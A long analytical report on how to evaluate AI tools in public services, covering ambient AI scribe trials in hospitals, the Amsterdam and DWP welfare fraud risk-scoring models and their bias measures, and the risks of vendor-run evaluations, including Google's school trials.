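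A comparison group doesn't remove effects that arrive with the tool, such as novelty. In the before-and-after study *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Some of that drop could be relief at getting help, which may fade. Novelty can also make a tool look worse, because people are slow with unfamiliar software. The main remedy is to follow users for longer, and the Wisconsin team found no sign that the effect on well-being changed during its trial.

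Hospitals may also introduce extra training and new working practices along with the scribe. While preparing for the Wisconsin trial, the hospital simplified its template for clinical notes and dropped an automatic list of the patient's diagnoses. Coding accuracy, the match between diagnoses in the note and those recorded for billing, fell from 79% to 35%. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it returned to 80% after the team restored the list and retrained staff. A study that began while accuracy was low and ended after the repair would have found a huge improvement and could have wrongly credited it to the scribe. To isolate the scribe's effect, an evaluator would have to give the comparison group similar training and better templates, but no scribe.

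### Comparison with the best available alternative

Most scribe studies compare the tool with clinicians' usual way of writing notes. This is the right comparison for a hospital that would otherwise do nothing, but a hospital that already employs human scribes, or could afford to, needs a comparison with them. A review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, describes a small pilot in one emergency department that made this comparison. For adult patients, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with the AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. The AI tool may still be the better purchase, because human scribes can be too expensive, as the Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* points out, so a buyer needs to compare costs as well as minutes.

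After its trial, the Wisconsin health system cut the number of clinicians using remote scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced its costs by $4.4 million. But only 12 of the 66 clinicians in the trial had worked with a scribe beforehand, and the team had excluded anyone unwilling to give up their scribe. The trial therefore provided little evidence of whether the AI tool was as good as the service it replaced.

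### Time, burnout and accuracy in three studies

The Wisconsin researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three groups, which started using Abridge's AI scribe at weeks 7, 13 and 19 of a 24-week trial, according to the registry data in Veeva's *Ambient AI for provider well being*. The researchers could therefore compare clinicians who had started with those still waiting. They analysed everyone by assigned group, however much they used the scribe. The hospital and a federal grant paid for the trial. Abridge provided no funding, but the protocol paper lists the company among the authors' affiliations.

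Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour, but that estimate depended on a few extreme values. When the researchers excluded the top 3% of observations, it dropped to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, quotes the hospital's chief medical information officer as saying that a trial like this "provides indisputable data". The release announces a cut in documentation time of 30 minutes a day, which matches the less robust estimate for out-of-hours work rather than the 22 minutes for notes.

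The trial had two primary outcomes, burnout and professional fulfilment. The researchers had split the usual 5% risk of a false positive between them, so each needed a p-value below 0.025. The burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.62. Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points with a p-value of 0.04, which many studies would count as a success, but the researchers reported no significant gain because it missed their threshold.

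The multi-site study is much larger but did not allocate scribes at random. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 "adopters" at five American academic health systems with 6,772 "non-adopters", who worked in the same areas but had no access to a scribe. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports that adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation in an eight-hour day and 13 minutes less in the records system overall. They may have used some of the saved time to check notes or answer patients' messages. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

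| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Five health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised to two scribes or usual care | Randomised start dates | Adopters and non-adopters, not randomised |
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 8,581 |
| Time on notes | Nabla: 9.5% less per note; DAX: no significant change | 22 minutes less a day | 16 minutes less a day (10%) |
| Work outside hours | Not a main outcome | 30 minutes less; 11 without extreme values | 3 minutes less, not significant |
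| Burnout or exhaustion | Lower by 0.23 (Nabla) and 0.32 (DAX) on a 0–4 scale | Lower by 0.44 on a 1–5 scale | Not measured |
| Accuracy | Physicians "occasionally" noticed clinically significant errors | Average 4.44 out of 5 in sampled notes | Not reported |

Heavy users in the multi-site study, who used a scribe for at least half of their notes, saved 27 minutes a day on documentation. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that only 32% of adopters used it that much. Since clinicians chose how often to use the scribe, the extra saving may partly reflect differences between the people and clinics it suits and those it doesn't. The figure for residents, who are doctors in training, is stranger, at 114 fewer minutes in the records system per eight-hour day. Residents may benefit that much, but they also move between departments,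 and a move to lighter duties around the time of adoption would look like a saving from the scribe.

In the UCLA trial, work exhaustion fell at least as much with DAX Copilot as with Nabla, even though DAX users had no clear time savings. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the multi-site study, similarly doubts that such modest time savings can fully explain the lower burnout found in earlier research. Scribes may make the work less tiring without making it much shorter, which would fit the experiments in which AI reduced mental effort but barely saved time. However, everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and burnout scores come from questionnaires. People may give better answers because they expect the tool to help, or worse ones because they are still waiting for it, and random allocation can't prevent this.

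The evidence on accuracy is weaker because it lacks a comparison with notes written without AI. UCLA's physicians rated the frequency of clinically significant errors in AI notes at 2.7 or 2.8 on a five-point scale, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. There is no matching figure for notes that physicians wrote themselves, which also contain omissions and mistakes. The Wisconsin team scored nearly 8,000 sampled notes for quality, but Afshar and Baumann present no equivalent scores for human-written notes. Those scores are therefore not enough to support Consultant360's claim that the saving came "without loss of note quality". The Wisconsin team did compare billing codes, and notes made with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10 against 5.94 for the rest. But clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so the two sets may have covered different kinds of visit.

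Results also vary a lot between sites, even for one product. Fox reports in *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* that Atrium Health, an American hospital group, compared 112 users of Microsoft's DAX with 103 other clinicians over 180 days and found few significant differences. Microsoft had reported that clinicians at another health system spent 24% less time drafting notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of the evidence on time savings as low. The review's estimate of the likely range of effects on burnout in a new setting includes no effect.

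### The Great Ormond Street evaluation

NHS England promoted scribes across the English health service in January 2026. The supporting evaluation reported 23.5% more direct interaction with patients and 8.2% shorter appointments, according to Hassey and Gooch's *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (2026). GOSH DRIVE, a unit at Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children in London, led the evaluation and published its full account in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An NHS programme, Frontline Digitisation, funded the work, according to the hospital's *GOSH pilots AI tool to give clinicians more quality-time with patients*. The British company TORTUS supplied the software and says it "co-ran" the evaluation.

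At five sites, observers sat in on about ten ordinary consultations per clinician and recorded how the clinician spent the time. The clinician then received the scribe, and the observers recorded about ten more. The executive summary calls this a "controlled, pre-post design", but each clinician was compared only with their own earlier practice, and no group of clinicians went without the scribe during the second set of observations.

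The study used observers with timers, who are more reliable than users' memories, and compared clinicians with themselves, which removes fixed differences between people. It also kept each site on one version of the software, whereas the Wisconsin researchers could not control updates during their trial.

The evaluation is much smaller than its headline figure suggests, though. Digital Health reported in *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows 'transformative' patient benefits* that the study evaluated more than 17,000 patient encounters, but 16,384 of the 17,452 encounters with the scribe had no observer in the room. The figures on direct care and appointment length come from 2,095 observed consultations by 104 clinicians, and about half of those consultations took place before the scribe was introduced.

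The median share of consultation time spent on direct care rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, an increase of 16.5 percentage points, or 23.6% in relative terms. Averaging the change for each clinician gives an increase of 14.1 points. Appointment length fell by 8.2% using medians and by 5.9% using clinician averages. GOSH DRIVE reasonably preferred medians because the data contained extreme values, but the executive summary gives only the larger figure for each measure.

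The rise in direct care is too large and sudden for a general trend to explain. But it follows almost automatically from the definition, because observers counted direct care only when the clinician was doing nothing else, and a scribe removes typing. Whether clinicians saved time overall is less clear, because the analysts excluded tasks that began after the patient had left, including any correction of the draft. The 5.9% reduction in appointment length is small enough that the evaluation needed a comparison group to show what caused it, because outcomes can change by that much without a scribe. In the UCLA trial, for example, writing time, a different outcome, fell by 7% among physicians who had no scribe.

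Support for clinicians changed along with the software. Clinicians at the observed sites had to complete training before using the scribe, and they built personal note templates. The main analysis excluded anyone who had fewer than the required number of observations or departed from the protocol. The results therefore apply to clinicians who had good support and met the study's requirements, and a hospital that buys only the licences may do worse.

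The team used surveys and interviews instead of scoring the notes for accuracy, because in an earlier pilot it had found no consistent improvement in quality and very poor agreement between the people marking the notes. The executive summary still lists better documentation among the benefits. Patients' overall satisfaction did not differ significantly with and without the scribe, although parents were more positive with it when they compared the visit with a previous one. In November 2026, *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, a page from the NHS innovation body Health Innovation West Midlands, still described the technology's impact on cost and safety as "not well understood".

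### When randomising is impractical

A simple before-and-after study is cheap, quick and acceptable to staff. It can be convincing when a long-stable outcome changes sharply on the day the tool arrives. Several baseline measurements, spread over months, would show whether the outcome was stable. Researchers still use the design for scribes, as in *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026), a study at several hospitals. But it is poorly suited to measuring small effects, such as the time savings in the better-controlled scribe studies.

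Organisations can often stagger the introduction of a scribe when they can't maintain a permanent comparison group. Few can train everyone at once, so some people have to wait. The Wisconsin team staggered its trial for this reason, and because every clinician would eventually get the tool. Great Ormond Street's first three sites also started one after another. If the team had drawn lots for the order and also sent observers to the waiting sites, it would have had a comparison group without denying anyone the scribe, though it would have needed more observers.

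In a staggered rollout, later weeks contain more users than earlier ones, so the analysis has to separate the effect of the scribe from other changes over time. Once the last group has started, nobody is left for comparison, and the study can't show whether the benefit lasts beyond that point. Staggering also doesn't help much if people choose when to use the tool. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that Stanford introduced DAX Copilot to its emergency department in stages, but physicians decided at each visit whether to switch it on. The review of emergency medicine describes an academic department where documentation took 28% less time with the same product, but physicians had mostly used it for less serious cases and patients who needed no interpreter, whose notes might have been quicker to write anyway.

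Evaluators usually use matching when a pilot has already begun. They find clinicians or sites without the tool that resemble those with it, or give more weight to the most similar ones, and then compare how results change in the two groups. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* used a weighted comparison group and found that scribe users spent 15.9% less time on notes per appointment, a larger effect than either product achieved in the UCLA trial. The scribe may have worked better there, or its users may have differed in ways that the records didn't capture, which is also a possible problem with the Department for Work and Pensions' regression for Copilot. When evaluators match whole sites, a new manager or a staff shortage can affect everyone at one clinic. With only one site in each group, they can't separate the effect of such an event from the effect of the tool,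 however many consultations each site records.

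## Risk-scoring pilots in welfare

A welfare agency uses a risk-scoring model to estimate how likely each benefit claim is to be wrong, then investigates the claims that score above a threshold. Developers train the model on old claims whose outcome the agency already knows. The model calculates which details, such as a person's assets or the number of addresses on file, tended to accompany errors or fraud, and uses them to score each new claim.

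An employee usually has a chance to fix a mistake made by Copilot or a scribe, but after a mistake by a risk-scoring model, a claimant may have to hand over bank statements, receive an unannounced visit or wait longer for rent money. Time savings are therefore a poor guide to whether an agency should adopt the model. Software can screen thousands of claims in minutes, but if it sends more honest people to investigators than caseworkers did, the agency loses the time it saved to extra investigations.

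### Hit rates and caseworker baselines

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. A model flags 1,000 of them for investigation:

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 350 | 8,650 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, here 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15%. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags, 850 ÷ 9,500 = 8.9%. The false negative rate is the share of wrong claims that the model misses, 350 ÷ 500 = 70%.

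Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, is (150 + 8,650) ÷ 10,000 = 88%. A rule that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate without finding any of the wrong claims. When few claims are wrong, accuracy depends mostly on how rarely the model flags people.

If the agency had picked 1,000 claims at random, it would have found about 50 wrong ones. The model found 150, three times as many. But few agencies pick claims at random. If experienced caseworkers choose 1,000 claims and 12% are wrong, they find 120. The model then finds only 1.25 times as many, or 30 more per 1,000 investigations. Both ratios are correct, and a sponsor can choose which to publish.

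The comparison is fair only if the model and the caseworkers flag similar numbers of claims. A model can raise its hit rate by flagging only the most obvious cases. A model with a better hit rate can also do more harm if it flags more claims. At a 15% hit rate, flagging 1,500 claims would put 1,275 people with correct claims under investigation, compared with 880 under the caseworkers.

### Errors among unflagged claims

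A real agency that investigates only flagged claims can fill in just the top row of the table. It knows it found 150 wrong claims, but it could have missed 35 or 1,000.

To estimate that number, the agency has to investigate some unflagged claims at random. In the example, it would find about 19 wrong claims in a random sample of 500, or 3.9%. Allowing for chance, it could conclude that it had missed between 200 and 500 wrong claims. It would also have to check about 480 people whose claims were correct. This is a real burden, though the agency can spread it evenly and keep the check light.

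Random samples also improve the next model. A model trained only on claims that caseworkers found suspicious can't learn to detect kinds of error that caseworkers never looked for. Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch agency that pays benefits for costs such as childcare, describes random samples as the foundation of its supervision. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) reports that an expert committee reviewing Rotterdam's welfare model recommended using random samples alongside algorithmic and manual selection.

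### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article is from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

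The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to run fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also had good reason to worry about discrimination. A national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

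The developers chose a type of model that shows how much each detail adds to a person's score. It used 15 details, including assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry, described human checks at three stages. One employee would decide whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also carried out data protection and human rights assessments, and hired the consultancy Deloitte.

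It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients. In March 2022 the council called for the project to stop, arguing that such heavy use of personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed some of the variables the council had objected to, including age, and continued the project.

### Bias tests before launch

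The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
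|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (100% minus the hit rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appeared to treat non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted different groups to bear an equal burden of needless investigation.

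That choice has a consequence that is easy to miss. For any group:

wrongly flagged share of all applicants = false positive rate × share who did not need investigating

The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not need investigating. If the city had equalised the share of all applicants wrongly flagged at 14% in both groups, the false positive rates would have been 26% and 35%, so a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about 30% more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch one. No threshold or retraining can equalise both measures while the groups differ in this way, unless the model stops making false positives. The difference is also uncertain, because it depends on staff judgements that the city admitted were subjective.

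The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, they gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more, and they did the reverse among those who had not. This removed most of the gap between the two groups in the share of applicants wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

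Based on these test results, the city confidently stated in the model's public register entry that the model was better than staff at judging which applications needed investigating, and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last updated in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still includes both claims and omits the results of the live pilot. This may be neglect, but someone who reads only the entry would see only the favourable evidence.

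### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, while its hit rate barely differed from the caseworkers'. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others.

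The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A threshold suited to the training data would therefore flag too many real applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the gap between women and men may have been due to chance. If the model had flagged 7% of the 1,600 applications and been wrong about half the time, it would have wrongly flagged only 56 people. With equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22% gap would mean about 31 women and 25 men. Chance could easily produce that difference, even if the model had flagged twice as many people. The pilot was probably too small to show whether the model was fair to women, but it was large enough to show that the earlier tests had not settled the question.

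The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may differ because false positives were counted differently. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 people and are wrong about 38 (54%), while a model flags 100 and is wrong about 50. The model has a lower share of mistaken flags, but 12 more people face a needless investigation. Since the city had set out to investigate fewer people, the number of mistaken flags matters at least as much as the share.

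The sources also disagree about how the model was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The register entry fits the second account better, because it describes employees checking applications after the model had flagged them. If that account is right, the caseworker baseline came from an earlier period and has the same weakness as a before-and-after study of scribes. Staff could refer unflagged applications that worried them, but unlike a random sample, these referrals could not be used to estimate how many errors the model missed.

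### Why the city stopped, and how the results came out

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. The project's manager had wanted about another 12 months of testing. Given the small numbers, settling the question would have taken more testing, but that would also have exposed more applicants to a model with no clear advantage over caseworkers. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

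When Amsterdam stopped its pilot, it left the caseworkers' own bias in place. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. A model's error rates by group are useful only when compared with those of the process it would replace. Amsterdam had both sets of figures for its earlier tests and used them to correct the model, but it did not change the caseworkers' screening.

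Meuwese and colleagues note that the final evaluation went to a council committee in February 2024. In April the council agreed to end the project. So the city disclosed a disappointing result to elected politicians, unlike agencies that drop welfare prototypes without explanation, but the public got the detailed figures through journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city immediately handed over the model and its documents after a records request in 2023, when it was still confident that the system was fair.

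Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city to run the tests honestly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, outsiders could check the error rates without seeing anyone's file.

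### The Universal Credit advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar model on a much larger scale. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model flags requests that look fraudulent, and an employee decides whether to pay. The department made 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25.

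Information about the model came out slowly. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* describes how the legal charity learned of the trial from the department's 2021–22 accounts. The department later told Parliament that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns, but did not publish the results, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

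After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department agreed to publish its analysis of bias. It did so in July 2025 with the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025. For each group, it compared the likelihood of a flag, and the likelihood that a flag was correct, with those of a reference group. A value of 1 means no difference:

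| Group | Reference group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers a higher flag rate for a group reasonable if flags on that group are also more often correct. This could justify some of the extra flags on people aged 16–24, but not those on people aged 55–65, whose flags were much less often correct. The department acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups.

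The model's flags were about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but it flagged non-UK nationals' requests at more than twice the rate. By the measure Amsterdam chose, it therefore wrongly flagged non-UK nationals about 2.3 times as often as UK nationals. The equivalent figure for non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's first model was 1.3, and the city corrected that model before launch. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", promised to retrain its model and kept using it.

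The department tested only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its questions about the others. It also counted a flag as correct whenever an employee refused the advance, so a wrongful refusal would improve the model's score. The median delay was one day for flagged claimants whose advances staff approved. This suggests most false positives did limited harm, but the median doesn't show how long the worst-affected claimants waited.

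### Three times better than random

The department reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a random sample. For the comparison, analysts combined random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that they sampled the same fraction of each group, which would make the combined sample representative of all requests. If the combined sample had been half high-risk and half low-risk requests, the ratio could not have exceeded 2.

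This design has two strengths that Smart Check apparently lacked. Investigating some low-risk requests lets the department estimate how much fraud the model misses. Staff also don't know which requests the model flagged, so they are less likely to refuse an advance just because of its score.

But the department published the ratio without the hit rate or the false negative rate. The ratio would be the same if fraud were found in 58% of flagged requests and 20% of the random sample, or in 2.9% and 1%. In the second case, about 97 of every 100 flagged people would have done nothing wrong.

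The ratio also doesn't compare the model with the obvious alternatives. Before the model, the department required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying an advance. A comparison with random selection can't show how much fraud those appointments would catch, or how well experienced caseworkers would choose whom to check, though checking everyone may be inefficient. The department credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud, but it doesn't separate the model's effect from those of other fraud controls operating at the time.

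Similar tools may follow. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had piloted models for claims involving people living together, self-employment, capital and housing. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported obtaining internal analyses that found disparities in several pilot tools.

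### Secrecy and fraud prevention

In December 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published a transparency record titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department withheld 17 entries under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts information whose release could harm the prevention or detection of crime. The withheld entries include those on the model's design, its training data and how often the department uses it.

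The case for secrecy is strongest for the details that produce a score and the threshold for a flag, because an organised fraudster who knew them could adjust many false claims until they passed. Amsterdam's openness about the 15 details Smart Check used is only weak evidence against this, because Smart Check ran for a few months and mainly looked for errors by real applicants, who can't easily change their housing or benefit history.

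The argument that disclosure helps fraudsters is much weaker for results. Knowing that 15% or 50% of flags are correct doesn't tell a fraudster how to avoid being flagged. There is a stronger case for withholding the number of requests flagged, since a very low figure might embolden people. But the department has already published flag rates by age and nationality, which would be more useful to someone inventing a false identity than an overall hit rate. It could publish the hit rate, the false negative rate and a comparison with caseworkers without revealing which details the model uses.

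Outsiders can inspect more sensitive material in confidence. After hearing concerns about discrimination, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, sent staff to the department, where they saw classified information. The IMA closed its inquiry in August 2026, satisfied that the safeguards were effective and that the model did not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

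This is useful assurance about the model's inputs, but it doesn't explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, because other details can correlate with nationality. The IMA may have seen evidence that resolves this, but it published no error rates, so claimants cannot check its conclusion.

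## Evaluations run or paid for by the vendor

The Department for Work and Pensions tested its own fraud model and decided which results to publish. A company that evaluates a tool it sells has a similar conflict of interest, and usually more control, because it owns the software and the records of how people used it. A vendor-run evaluation is one that the tool's seller or developer designs, carries out, analyses or pays for. Vendors can take on some of these roles without the others, and each role affects different choices:

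| What the vendor does | Choices this can affect |
|---|---|
| Supplies free licences | Which tools get a trial, which version people use, how long the trial lasts |
| Chooses the sites | How keen, skilled and well equipped the users are |
| Designs the test | The outcome, the comparison group, the length of follow-up |
| Holds the usage data | Who counts as a user, what outsiders can check |
| Analyses the results | Exclusions, statistical adjustments, subgroups |
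| Co-writes the report | Which results reach the summary, and in what words |
| Approves publication | Whether and when anyone else sees the results |

Random allocation protects against only some of the bias a vendor can introduce. In the Copilot study, for example, Microsoft's marketing team had recruited the 66 firms, and randomisation couldn't make them typical. A vendor could also run a properly randomised trial and then choose a flattering outcome to report, or not publish the results at all.

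It matters less that a vendor pays for a study if it gives up the other roles. If an outside team designs and analyses the trial, and the contract lets that team publish whatever it finds, the vendor can still choose which of its products to test and what question to fund, but it can't withhold an unfavourable result. A vendor can also help run a study that someone else pays for. An NHS programme paid for the Great Ormond Street evaluation of AI scribes, but the company that made the scribe says it "co-ran" the work.

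It is easy to overlook which sites and software versions an evaluation tested. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics across Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to study AI Consult, an assistant that advises clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda had already put decision trees into its medical records, found them too rigid, and tried an earlier assistant based on a language model. It brought some improvements in care, but Penda still had to increase its use and avoid overwhelming clinicians with alerts. Fixing those problems before a large study makes sense, but it means the study tested a refined version in an organisation with years of practice. A health ministry starting from paper records shouldn't expect the same result.

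### Developer-commissioned and independent studies

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of education programmes in the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government research database. It counted a study as developer-commissioned if the developer had conducted or funded it. Within the same programme, these studies found average effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. The education magazine Kappan, describing an earlier draft, put the sample at more than 150 studies.

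The comparison within programmes matters because developers might pay for trials mainly when they have a good product, which would produce larger effects without any bias. The team found that the programmes developers evaluated were not simply more effective, according to the abstract in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). They also adjusted for other features of the studies and programmes.

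They are less sure about the cause. They saw some signs that developers "bury" disappointing results more often than independent researchers do. A government or foundation that funds a study usually expects a report whatever the result, but a developer can decide not to release one. According to Kappan, Wolf also raised the possibility that developers write their own tests or leave out students who are unlikely to benefit.

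Withholding weaker results could produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose a programme truly raises scores by 0.10 SD, and a developer runs many small trials, each with a typical chance error of 0.10 SD. If the developer publishes only the better half, the published average will be about 0.18 SD, or 1.8 times the true effect, even if every published number is accurately reported. An independent team that publishes all its trials will average 0.10 SD.

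There is also good evidence that the choice of test matters. A review of 645 studies by Cheung and Slavin, summarised by the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. A later review of 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies, summarised by EdCentral, also found larger effects on tests made by researchers or developers. These findings support one explanation for the developer effect, but they aren't a second measurement of the 1.7. The studies also share some authors and much of their data, so they aren't independent confirmations.

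Cheung and Slavin found the same doubling in small trials compared with large ones. One possible reason is that researchers can give a handful of schools more help than anyone could give a whole country. The resulting gains are real, but a buyer who gets only the software won't see them. AI pilots are often small, short and dependent on the vendor's own measures, so they have several of these risk factors. Multiplying the ratios together would be wrong, though, because the same studies tend to have all of these features.

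### Three school trials with Google's models

All of this research concerns older education programmes, most of them with no AI. Google has since helped to run several trials of its own models in schools, and three of them had quite different safeguards:

| | Gemini in Sierra Leone | First Eedi trial | Second Eedi trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Google DeepMind and Fab AI | Google and Eedi | Eedi and Google DeepMind |
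| Who measured learning | Oxford MeasurEd, a separate testing firm | Eedi's own platform | A standardised test from the company Renaissance |
| Main comparison | Ordinary lessons | Human tutors and written hints | Includes human tutors |
| Pupils | 1,763 | 165 | 1,525 |
| What is public | Registration, analysis plans and results, but no data or code | Results | Registration |

### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

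From October to December 2025, 24 maths classes in Port Loko District used Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode in which the chatbot mostly asks guiding questions instead of giving answers, in about half of their lessons. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and their teachers planned and led the lessons. Another 24 classes carried on as usual. The researchers randomly assigned classes to the two groups within each school and grade, and trained the teachers of both groups.

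Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI published the results in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Google DeepMind led the collaboration, a Google researcher led the writing, and Fab AI led the evaluation. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation supported the work. Fab AI doesn't sell Gemini, but its investigators registered the trial as staff of Fab Inc. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023) discloses that Fab Inc had developed a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone.

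Oxford MeasurEd wrote the trial's maths tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini, a safeguard that many vendor studies lack. Half of the questions covered topics from the term and half covered wider or earlier material, so Google could not get a good result by teaching to its own test.

Pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). This estimate covers the 1,423 pupils who sat both the first and the final test, and adjusts for their starting scores. In an appendix, the estimate for all 1,637 pupils who sat the final test, including those who joined during the term, is 0.216 SD. Its interval is roughly −0.05 to 0.48, so it is not statistically significant.

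A co-author's interests could affect the choice between these two estimates. The revised analysis plan, Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, commits the team to interpreting both "jointly as the main results" and discussing any divergence. The report's main text gives the larger estimate and does not mention the other.

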